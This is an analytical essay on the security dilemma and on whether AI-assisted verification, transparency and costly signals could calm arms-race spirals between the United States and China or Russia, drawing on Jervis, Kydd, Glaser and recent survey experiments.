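# Can AI-Mediated Reassurance Reduce Security-Dilemma Spirals Between Rival Powers?

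## What the security dilemma is and what AI is supposed to change

In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. The steps can be new weapons, troops on alert or a new alliance. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) calls the result "a tightening spiral of hostility" that leaves neither side better off. Two states that each want only to be left alone can end up in an arms race or a war this way.

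Governments have long tried to slow such spirals with inspections, satellites, advance notice of exercises and hotlines between capitals. AI systems can now do part of that work by sorting satellite images, comparing reports and translating messages in minutes. They could help rival powers convince each other that no attack is coming, or they could give each side more to fear.

### Herz and Butterfield

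The political scientist John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz started from groups that live side by side with no authority above them, which international relations scholars call anarchy. Each group worries about attack, so it gathers power. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Because nobody ever feels entirely safe, Herz argued, the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" continues even if no group wants conquest. He thought the pattern was as old as human society and saw the atomic stand-off of 1950 as its extreme case.

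The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at the same time, in a lecture at the University of Notre Dame that appeared as *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*. Butterfield observed that people at war see only the enemy's sins, but that the historian, long afterwards, often finds two "half-rights", one too wilful and the other too proud, in a predicament that set them against each other. He stressed psychology rather than the structure that Herz emphasized. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) traces to Butterfield's 1951 book the claim that the "irreducible dilemma" arises because one set of leaders cannot enter into the fear that others have of them. A government knows that its own intentions are peaceful and cannot see how anyone could doubt it.

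Butterfield and Herz also disagreed about whether statesmen could overcome this mutual suspicion. According to Nicholas Wheeler's article *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, Butterfield saw no prospect of it, while Herz thought that rivals could come to understand each other's fear. Anyone who hopes that a better tool for informing or explaining would help is assuming that Herz was right.

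### How a spiral runs

Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict with positive feedback, in which conflict behaviour by each side draws more of the same from the other. The American political scientist Robert Jervis used the term "spiral model" for the account in which mutual fear drives this process between states that would both prefer peace. Booth and Wheeler explain in *The Perceptions of Robert Jervis* that he contrasted it with a "deterrence model", in which the conflict comes from an aggressor who sees restraint as weakness.

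The process begins with uncertainty about intentions, which Booth and Wheeler trace to two sources. Weapons are ambiguous, because even a shield can help its owner attack with a sword. And no government can fully know what another is thinking, especially when governments keep so much secret and sometimes deceive each other.

Faced with this uncertainty, a state arms for safety. The George W. Bush administration presented its missile defences as protection against a limited attack from countries such as Iran or North Korea. Critics at home and abroad thought the same defences could also help the United States carry out a first strike against a larger nuclear power. If American nuclear missiles destroyed most of the rival's arsenal on the ground, the defences might stop the few missiles that survived.

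The rival now has to interpret what it sees, and it leans towards the worst reading because too much suspicion wastes money and goodwill, while too much trust may end in defeat and occupation. The political scientist Barry Posen, quoted by Booth and Wheeler, wrote that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Even firm evidence that the neighbour is peaceful today doesn't show what its next government will want.

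The rival could respond with reassurance, but a government that has accepted the worst interpretation of the other side's actions will usually prefer to deter, with weapons, alerts or alliances of its own.

In the last step of the spiral, the first state assumes that its peaceful purpose is obvious and concludes that only a state with aggressive plans would object to its arms. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally suggested that a nation with no thought of aggression had no reason to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and recommended the Biblical saying "The guilty flee when no man pursueth" to any nation that complained. By that reasoning, Soviet protests would look like a sign of aggression even if they came from fear, and could only strengthen the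 case for more arms. Jervis attributes part of the détente of the 1970s to the fact that most American decision-makers had come to accept that Moscow might really fear an American attack.

Real cases are seldom pure security dilemmas. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and objected that Germany's new fleet could only be a weapon against Britain. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this position half correct. The German navy was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked that the Royal Navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade in any quarrel, as German planners knew.

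### When the dilemma is severe and when it is mild

If every defence frightened every neighbour equally, states would be at war far more often than they are. Jervis's explanation rests on two variables.

The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. In peacetime, if a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. In a crisis, an advantage for whoever strikes first makes waiting dangerous even for a state that wants peace.

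The second variable is whether others can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. Heavy mobile artillery, unlike fixed fortifications, can cross a border, and it helps to break fortifications. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor has to build offensive weapons that warn others of its plans. Jervis admits that many weapons are hard to classify, since tanks can lead an invasion or cut one off. Together the two variables give four possible worlds.

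| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | 1. Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reasons to strike first. | 2. The dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly secure at once. Most of history comes closest to this. |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | 3. No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can show what they are, and preparations for attack give warning. | 4. Doubly stable. States can protect themselves without threatening anyone. |

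Jervis places Europe before 1914 near the first world of this scheme, though he grants that Germany's ill-chosen policy explains much of what happened. Leaders expected the attacker to win quickly and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations, so once war looked likely each side wanted to mobilise first. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if leaders had understood the technology they already had, they would have been in the fourth world, with Germany and France each able to secure its frontier without threatening the other.

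No defence can reliably stop nuclear weapons, but a state with a second-strike force, one that can survive a first attack and retaliate, can deter an attack it cannot block. Jervis treats this deterrence as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. Submarine missiles suited this purpose best in 1978 because they were hard to find and probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, so one side could build more of them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

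### Where reassurance enters

A government deciding whether to arm also has to guess what its rival will do. Jervis models this choice with Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a rabbit. A security seeker, a state that arms only because it fears attack, ranks the outcomes as the hunters do. It most prefers that neither side arms, then that it arms alone, then that both arm, and least prefers that only its rival arms.

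If those outcomes have the illustrative values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If facing an armed rival unarmed would be a catastrophe, worth −7 instead of 1, *p* has to be above nine tenths, which is why very vulnerable states are so hard to reassure.

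Reassurance is what a state says or does to convince a rival that it does not intend to attack. In the model, it is an attempt to raise *p*. A greedy state, which wants gains beyond its own security and would exploit a rival's restraint, instead ranks arming alone first and mutual restraint second, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the same four values, arming is then worth one point more than restraint at any value of *p*. Raising *p* therefore does not change its choice in a single round, although Jervis notes that repeated dealings can make restraint worthwhile even here.

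States can reassure each other in several overlapping ways. A confidence-building measure, or CBM, is an agreed step, such as a hotline or notice of exercises, that makes military activity easier to read without limiting forces much. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations institute for disarmament research, describes CBMs as flexible tools to reduce ambiguity and mistrust or to prevent escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) distinguishes CBMs from traditional arms control, which works through agreed limits and reductions. An example of traditional arms control is New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear warheads and expired in February 2026.

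Verification means judging, from monitoring data, whether a state is keeping a commitment. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed, though the two looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how a radiation detector told them apart by their neutron signatures, which differed because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the purpose of verification as assuring each party that the others are complying, so that its own compliance does not put it at a disadvantage. Jervis thought inspection could ease the dilemma between states that would each cooperate if they expected the other to. Even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee a state's future intentions, but it could relieve immediate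 worries and warn of coming danger.

Transparency is broader than verification, because a state is transparent when others can see what forces it has and what those forces are doing, whether or not it has promised anything about them. Crisis communication is the exchange of messages between rival governments when a clash has begun or looks close. When Nikita Khrushchev offered in 1962 to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba, he also told John F. Kennedy that Soviet leaders understood they could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis reads the remark as reassurance that Kennedy had no reason to strike first. A rival may have reason to doubt such words, so much of the theory concerns costly signals, which are acts that a state with hostile aims would find too expensive or risky to imitate.

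### AI as a tool and AI as a threat

AI has two roles in the security dilemma. In AI-mediated reassurance, an AI system gathers, checks, explains or carries information that might calm a rival about missiles, troops or anything else. AI can also be the capability that frightens the rival, and states then need ways to reassure each other about it.

Much of the existing work concerns the second role. In an early Lawfare essay, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution argued that AI might produce a new security dilemma between great powers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) proposed confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI-enabled military systems, arguing that all countries share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. More recent work considers the most capable general systems rather than particular weapons. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the fear that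 the United States could use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. They doubt that AI would confer such a decisive advantage, but point out that a rival could still be tempted into preventive war if it believed AI might.

They also give an example of the worst-case reading. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as an extension of American state power. American leaders worry about China in turn. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

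Proposals for this second role include promises that others could check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a state could guarantee not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. This would be reassurance about AI, but checking it need not involve an AI system. Conversely, a program that counts missile launchers in satellite photographs provides reassurance by means of AI, even if neither government fears the other's software.

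### The hopeful argument

The argument that AI-mediated reassurance would weaken the spiral between two rivals has five premises and needs all of them. The first three are about states, and people argued over them long before AI. The last two are about the technology.

1. **Fear drives the rivalry.** Both states are security seekers. Each would reduce its arms, or at least stop adding to them, if it felt safe from the other.
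2. **A rival can believe reassurance.** A peaceful state has some way of showing its intentions that a hostile state could not copy just as easily.
3. **More information calms.** The more clearly each side sees the other's forces and activities, the less it fears an attack.
4. **AI improves the information.** AI systems can gather, check, explain or carry it more accurately, more quickly or with less intrusion than people using older tools.
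5. **AI does not add worse errors.** The false alarms, manipulation and misplaced trust that come with AI do less damage than the misunderstandings it removes.

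## Which rivalries are driven by fear

Reassurance can calm a government only if it is afraid. The standard advice for dealing with a rival that wants territory or dominance is to deter it. The political scientist Charles Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* that for American policy towards China and Russia, this would mean stronger military advantages, clear signals of resolve, and economic and political measures to weaken both. If either country is acting mainly out of fear, that policy gives it more reason to feel threatened.

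### How the same concession can calm or embolden

Jervis contrasted the spiral model with the deterrence model in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In both, a government misjudges how another will react. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the chapter, compares the two mistakes.

In the spiral model, one state makes the mistake of threatening another as punishment, expecting it to behave better. The target becomes frightened or angry, and it widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force. The first state then decides that it was too mild and threatens more. Two countries that began with a minor disagreement can end up at war.

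In the deterrence model, a state mistakenly makes a concession to satisfy a rival. The rival concludes that its threats worked and makes new demands. When the state later stands firm, the rival no longer believes its warnings and pushes too far.

A concession has opposite effects in the two models because the recipients explain it differently. A frightened government is unsure whether its rival means to attack, and a cancelled exercise is some evidence that it doesn't. An aggressor knows that it is the one planning to attack. It usually assumes that its opponent has guessed this, so it sees a concession as a sign of weakness.

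Other circumstances also affect how risky a concession is. Giving in to an illegitimate claim sets a wider precedent than giving in to a fair one. Strong states are more likely than weak ones to credit their own threats for what they receive. Conceding land or weapons also leaves the recipient better able to demand more. According to the lecture notes, some aggressors, such as the Kaiser's Germany, don't know they are aggressors. Conciliation may be safer with such a government because it doesn't think it has bullied anyone.

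Outsiders struggle to tell whether a government is frightened or aggressive. Both kinds buy weapons and object to their rivals' weapons, and threats can make a peaceful state behave like a hostile one.

### The arguments over 1914 and the 1930s

The First World War is the usual example of a spiral. Russia mobilised to support Serbia against Austria-Hungary. Germany's war plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready, so Germany could not let Russia get ahead in mobilising. Each government could describe its own steps as defensive.

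In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer disputed this view. He argued that Germany's leaders wanted world power and knowingly risked a general war when they promised Austria-Hungary their support in July 1914. By September the German chancellor had a programme of war aims that included French ore fields and a dependent Belgium. Fischer's critics replied that officials drew up the programme after the war began, so it could not show why Germany went to war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) again divided the responsibility among several governments.

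German fears were real, but they don't fit the spiral model neatly. The General Staff expected Russian rearmament to make a war on two fronts unwinnable by about 1917, and its chief, Helmuth von Moltke, had said in 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Even if the Tsar had convinced Berlin that he had no plan to attack, Germany would still have faced a much stronger Russia a few years later, perhaps under a less friendly government.

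Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. The political scientist Kai Quek studied the problem in laboratory games in which power shifted between the players, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but private information made no significant difference. Laboratory players differ greatly from the German General Staff, but the result suggests that better intelligence about Russian intentions might have slowed the mobilisations of July 1914 without removing the motive for a preventive war.

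The 1930s are the standard case for the deterrence model. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. Germany's claim looked fairly legitimate, which favoured conceding it, but almost every other consideration weighed against doing so. Germany was strong, the territory contained the Czech frontier fortifications, and Hitler knew he wanted far more than he had asked for.

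In March 1939 Hitler's troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands. Britain then guaranteed Poland, but Hitler discounted the warning. That August he told his generals that he had seen his enemies at Munich and that they were "little worms". Britain had misjudged Hitler, who then misjudged Britain, as the deterrence model describes. A clearer view of Hitler's aims would rightly have alarmed the British government.

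### Greedy states, security seekers and mixtures

Few governments are driven purely by fear or purely by ambition. In a 1992 article, Glaser argued that Jervis's two models leave out some types of adversary, most importantly the insecure greedy state, which wants to expand and also fears attack. Germany in 1914 was such a state if Fischer was even partly right about its expansionist aims. These states are hard to deal with because threats may discourage their ambitions but increase their fear, while concessions may ease their fear but encourage their ambitions. The least bad response is probably a defence that can hold ground but is of little use for attack, where the technology allows one.

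Offensive realists, most prominently the political scientist John Mearsheimer, think the distinction between greedy states and security seekers has little practical use. They argue that a great power can never know another's intentions well enough to relax, and that no higher authority will rescue it if it guesses wrong. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) calls great power competition endemic to the modern system of industrialised nation states. He writes that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete" (quoted in *India's World*).

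Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, supports the same conclusion, arguing that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it wants. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, goes further and finds that great powers are always in the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

According to this objection, fear does drive the rivalry, but nothing can be done about the fear. In his lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Van Evera reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception and calls those that grow out of security competition "tragic". In a tragic spiral, both governments may see each other quite accurately and still arm.

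Jervis's Stag Hunt helps to locate the disagreement in one payoff, the value *x* of facing an armed rival unarmed. With the earlier illustrative values for the other three outcomes, a security seeker should hold back only if the probability that its rival also holds back is above (2 − *x*)/(3 − *x*). If *x* is −97, that threshold is 99 per cent. Mearsheimer's position amounts to saying that for a great power *x* is so low that no evidence could raise the probability above the threshold.

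Defensive realists such as Glaser believe that competition is sometimes the more dangerous choice, even for a state that cares only about its security. Glaser and three other scholars replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). Defensive realists argue that a state with defensible borders or a second-strike force can survive a wrong guess, which raises *x* and lowers the threshold. A rival's conduct also shifts the odds somewhat, even if it never produces certainty. And arming makes the rival more likely to arm next time, a drawback that the simple game leaves out.

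Offensive realists are much more convincing about the long run than the short run. Jervis points out that inspection cannot guarantee future intentions. However, evidence can often show whether an army is preparing to attack this month.

### Whether seeing the rival's side helps

To calm a frightened rival, a government has to notice the rival's fear and its own part in causing it. Booth and Wheeler call this ability "security dilemma sensibility". It means taking seriously that the other side's military moves may come from fear, and that one's own moves may have provoked them. A government can do this without concluding that the rival is harmless. Ronald Reagan described acquiring something like this ability in his memoirs, where he wrote that three years in office had taught him, to his surprise, that many people at the top of the Soviet hierarchy were genuinely afraid of America.

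Scholars have often assumed that people who lack security-dilemma sensibility can gain it by imagining the other side's view. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) tested that assumption through parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, in which members of the public in each country judged the other country's conduct.

Abbe (2026) adds in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph, that the data date from 2016 and that the researchers used two scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and one around Hawaii. To induce perspective-taking, they asked respondents to consider the other side's perceptions first.

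American and Chinese respondents both attributed their own country's actions to defensive motives and the other's to aggression. The gap was larger among the Chinese respondents, who judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese ones. Perspective-taking made the Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but the Chinese respondents saw the American step as weakness and became more inclined to escalate. In the deterrence model, an aggressor reacts to a concession this way, but these respondents thought of their own country as the defender.

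People who try to imagine an opponent's thoughts may just picture the opponent they already believe in. *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) tested how well people do this in a survey of 839 people in the United States. Half rated why they themselves found either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, using nine kinds of possible harm. The other half guessed how worried people would answer. Those who shared the worry guessed well, but those who didn't landed within the range of real answers less often than random guessing would have. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not help. The survey involved no foreign enemy or deception, so a government trying to understand why missiles it considers obviously defensive frighten another country has a harder task.

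Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried other ways to soften such views, again using parallel surveys in the two countries, in early 2020 and mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, about trade, about nuclear weapons, or about how each side's fear feeds the other's. Theorists expect these considerations to ease the dilemma, but none easily reduced respondents' sense of threat.

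Some results are more encouraging. The Journal of Politics blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* reports that Americans asked to see an issue through a foreign leader's eyes mostly kept their views on cooperation, but independents and moderate Republicans moved quite a lot towards supporting a treaty. Abbe also describes a simulated arms race with Canadian participants in which pairs reached more peaceful outcomes when both partners were good at taking the other's perspective. These partners negotiated face to face and could correct a wrong guess, unlike people filling in a survey. Abbe therefore recommends "perspective seeking", in which officials look for information that could prove their picture of the rival wrong.

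Surveys of ordinary citizens probably reveal more about presidents and generals than one would think. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the general public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the difference between the two groups. In other work with Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy, he found that quick, intuitive judgement favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought leans towards diplomacy. Their evidence included a time-pressure experiment and Cold War texts by American foreign policy elites. If that holds in a crisis, leaders will be most inclined to see the other side as an aggressor when they have the least time to check.

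### The United States and China

The case that fear drives the rivalry between China and the United States is strongest for nuclear weapons. Duck of Minerva's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* reports that Chinese strategists increasingly believe American non-nuclear weapons threaten China's nuclear forces. On this view, China is enlarging its arsenal so that some of it would survive a first strike. Americans who see these missiles as a means of coercion then call for more of the weapons that worried Beijing. Abbe finds that each country describes the other as expansionist and escalatory, and cites scholars who dispute that China seeks global dominance.

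The case for greed rests mainly on territory. Beijing claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force, although Taiwan could not invade the mainland. In the South China Sea, China rejected a 2016 tribunal ruling against most of its claims. It also put military facilities on artificial islands in the Spratlys after Xi Jinping said in 2015 that it had no intention of militarising them. Even APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, an appeal for Washington to consider how its policies look from Beijing, expresses doubt that either country's intentions are really defensive.

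Each reading is partly right, so China fits Glaser's insecure greedy state better than either pure type. Beijing would probably want Taiwan even if it felt perfectly safe, and it would probably worry about its missile silos even if Taiwan did not exist. Coercion may not work well on its desire for Taiwan either. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that approval of a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute fell if he made them under American military threats. Approval rose if he cited the harm conflict would do to China's development or accepted United Nations mediation.

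American opinion of China has hardened since Kertzer and his colleagues collected their data. Abbe cites surveys in which the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024. In 2026, 71 per cent still viewed it unfavourably, though opinion had improved somewhat. She suspects that Americans might now respond to a Chinese concession much as the Chinese respondents did to an American one.

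### The United States and Russia

Those who think Russia acts from fear point first to NATO's expansion. The alliance took in former Soviet allies in 1999 and three former Soviet republics in 2004, and in 2008 it declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day join. The United States had also left the treaty that limited missile defences, and it later built an interceptor site in Romania. Western governments saw all this as protection for nervous countries, but a Russian planner could see a hostile alliance moving closer and working on missile defences.

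Russia's conduct in Ukraine is evidence against this view. The US Army shipped its last tanks out of Germany in 2013, a year before Russia annexed Crimea. In 2021 Vladimir Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in 2022 he claimed four more Ukrainian regions, including land that his army didn't hold. Finland's entry into NATO in 2023 added some 1,300 kilometres to the alliance's border with Russia, but Moscow at first moved troops away from that border to fight in Ukraine. A government that mainly feared a NATO attack would have been very unlikely to do so.

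Fear of NATO may explain some of Moscow's hostility to the West and probably explains much of its nuclear policy, but it poorly explains Russia's annexations of Ukrainian territory.

### Conflicts of interest and misread intentions

The governments that disagree over Taiwan, or over who should rule Crimea, understand each other's positions fairly well but want incompatible things. More information about the other side's aims will not settle such a dispute, although a compromise might. Knowing what a rival would fight for can still keep both sides from starting a war by accident. In early 2022, the United States published accurate intelligence that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and Russia, which had insisted that its troops were on exercises, invaded anyway.

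Evidence can help when one government might misread the other's intentions. If an exercise near Taiwan really is an exercise, evidence of that could prevent a dangerous response, whatever the two governments think about the island's future. Satellites, inspectors and AI systems that sort images can all contribute to this evidence.

Some fears are about what a rival could do, regardless of what it intends. China's fear that American conventional weapons could destroy most of its nuclear missiles is partly of this kind. Better information about those weapons might reassure Beijing if they could not do this, but would confirm the fear if they could. In that case, only a change in the weapons themselves would reduce it.

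## What makes a reassurance believable

In early 2022, Russia described its troop build-up near Ukraine as exercises. Its neighbours could infer almost nothing from this about what Russia would do next, because it would have said the same thing if it really had been holding exercises. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it.

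Cheap talk can be useful when the speaker has no reason to lie. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane can wave to show which side they will take. In a security dilemma, almost every government has a reason to lie. A greedy state wants its rival unarmed, and so does a security seeker that has decided to arm out of fear. For this reason, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990, a promise to cooperate in a Stag Hunt is poor evidence of what the speaker will do.

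### How convincing a signal has to be

In the earlier Stag Hunt, a security seeker got 4 from mutual restraint, 3 from arming alone and 2 from mutual arming. If restraint against an armed rival is worth 0, holding back is the better choice only when the probability that the rival will also hold back is above 2/3. If the security seeker expects another security seeker to hold back and a greedy state to arm, then *q*, the probability that the rival is a security seeker, must be above 2/3.

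A government that puts *q* at 0.5 will therefore arm. Now it receives a signal, which might be a speech, a troop withdrawal or a set of data. If a share *a* of security seekers would send that signal, and a share *b* of greedy states, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

*q*′ = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

| Security seekers that would send it | Greedy states that would send it | Probability that the sender is a security seeker | Best response |
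|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.50 | Arm |
| 90% | 60% | 0.60 | Arm |
| 90% | 20% | 0.82 | Hold back |

The signal in the second row is real evidence of peaceful intentions, but a rational government would still arm after receiving it. The signal would change that decision only if fewer than 45 per cent of greedy states were willing to send it. For a more suspicious government, which starts with a 0.2 probability that its rival is peaceful, the limit is about 11 per cent.

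A rival's failure to send a signal is also evidence about its motives. If it doesn't send the signal in the third row, the probability that it is a security seeker falls from 0.5 to about 0.11. A peaceful government that turns inspectors away because it has embarrassing secrets will look much like a greedy one.

AI helps only if it makes the signal harder for a greedy state to send. Making the signal easier for security seekers to send achieves little, because even if all of them sent the one in the second row, the probability would reach only 0.63. Suppose the signal is a troop withdrawal, and 60 per cent of greedy states would fake one if they expected to get away with it. If AI-assisted monitoring deterred two thirds of them, the withdrawal would match the signal in the third row. AI could also make withdrawals less believable by making convincing footage of them easy to fabricate.

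### Kydd's two-round game

Kydd built a theory of reassurance on costly signals in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes explain why trustworthy states would be more willing. Both types lose equally when a rival exploits their restraint, but a greedy state that holds back also gives up its own chance to exploit the rival.

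In Kydd's model, two states each decide whether to hold back or arm, see what the other did, and then decide again in a second round. The first round might concern one class of missile and the second the whole arsenal. The stakes of the first round are α times those of the second.

The values from the earlier example show how the first round can separate the two types. A greedy state has the same values, except that it gets 4 from arming alone and 3 from mutual restraint. Each state again starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the other is a security seeker. Suppose security seekers hold back in the first round and greedy states arm.

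A greedy state could also hold back to appear peaceful. In the first round, it would get 3 instead of 4 against a security seeker and 0 instead of 2 against another greedy state. If the rival is equally likely to be either type, the greedy state loses 1.5α on average by pretending. A security seeker would then trust it in the second round, giving it 4 instead of 2, an average gain of 1 at the same odds. Pretending therefore leaves the greedy state worse off when α is above 2/3.

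If the rival is also peaceful, a security seeker that holds back in the first round gains α immediately and then receives 4 instead of 2 in the second round. If the rival is greedy, the security seeker loses 2α by holding back. The average gain is 1 − α/2, which is positive when α is below 2.

Only security seekers hold back when the stakes are between 2/3 and 2, so they can recognise each other after one round. At lower stakes, some greedy states also hold back to look like security seekers, and at higher stakes even security seekers are afraid to go first. If each state starts with a trust of only 0.2, the workable range shrinks to between about 0.22 and 0.29. Kydd concluded that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", which offensive realists think is impossible. Even if Kydd is right, a very suspicious government would need to know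 its rival's priorities remarkably well to choose stakes within so narrow a range.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates. They told each player their own type, peaceful or hostile, and the odds that their partner was peaceful. The players then played both rounds for small sums of money and guessed their partner's type between rounds.

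The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Peaceful players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were in the middle.

The students still cooperated much less than the model predicts. With all levels of trust combined, peaceful pairs cooperated just over 40 per cent of the time at best, and 54 per cent when players knew that two thirds of potential partners were peaceful. When only one third were, 60 to 80 per cent of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate, even at middling stakes. Players who armed when holding back would have served them better judged their partners correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who held back. Experienced officials might do better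 than students, but they would also have much more to lose.

### Four kinds of cost

Signals in Kydd's model are costly because the sender gives up a chance to exploit the other side. Governments can bear other kinds of cost. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts the costs by whether the sender bears them now or later, and whether the amount depends on what it does afterwards. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the resulting four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

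| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continued verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
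| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost through its later conduct | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

In Quek's experiments, the first three kinds of cost made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. Most of Quek's examples are about showing resolve, as when a state builds bomb shelters to back up a threat of war. If the state does fight, it recovers part of the expense because fewer of its people die.

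Reassurance is harder, as Patell and Guest show for a United States that might be close to overwhelming power through AI. An America that planned to use that power against its rivals would have even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a preventive war in the meantime, so it would accept any sunk or instalment cost that a peaceful America would. A useful cost therefore has to be one that the sender bears only if it turns aggressive. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its promise.

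They doubt that even this would be enough in the most extreme case. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and the next president might not share the intentions of the one who made the promise.

The same reasoning weakens some of the examples in *Decoding Intentions*. A government that invests in testing facilities shows that it takes the reliability of its AI seriously, but a government planning an attack would want reliable weapons too. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also warn that some signals are unintentional. Private companies lead much of AI development, and a rival may mistake a company's decision about releasing a model for a message from that company's government.

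### Concessions that leave the sender exposed

The most direct way for a state to show that it has no plans to attack is to get rid of the forces it would need, but those forces usually help with defence as well. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a security-seeking state can often demonstrate its motives only through steps that make it more vulnerable to an aggressor. Smaller steps are less convincing because a greedy state can take them too.

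Even in Jervis's "doubly stable" world, where defence has the advantage and looks different from attack, a peaceful state has trouble showing that it is peaceful. Montgomery points out that greedy states also buy defensive weapons there, because those weapons work best. Other states therefore learn little from the purchase, and a peaceful state has to make a large concession to stand out. According to Montgomery, states can reveal their motives safely only when attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage.

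In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to limit the risk in *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a series of conciliatory steps and takes the first without waiting for a deal. It invites the other side to respond in kind, and takes bigger risks only if the other side does. The Belfer Center explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

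Under GRIT, a second signal can raise trust above the threshold when the first falls short, if the two are independent. If 90 per cent of security seekers and 60 per cent of greedy states would send each signal, the first raises trust from 0.5 to 0.6 and the second raises it to 0.69, just above the threshold. But a greedy state that has faked the first step will probably fake the second, so later steps have to require larger sacrifices. That brings back Montgomery's problem, though by then the sender has seen how its rival responded.

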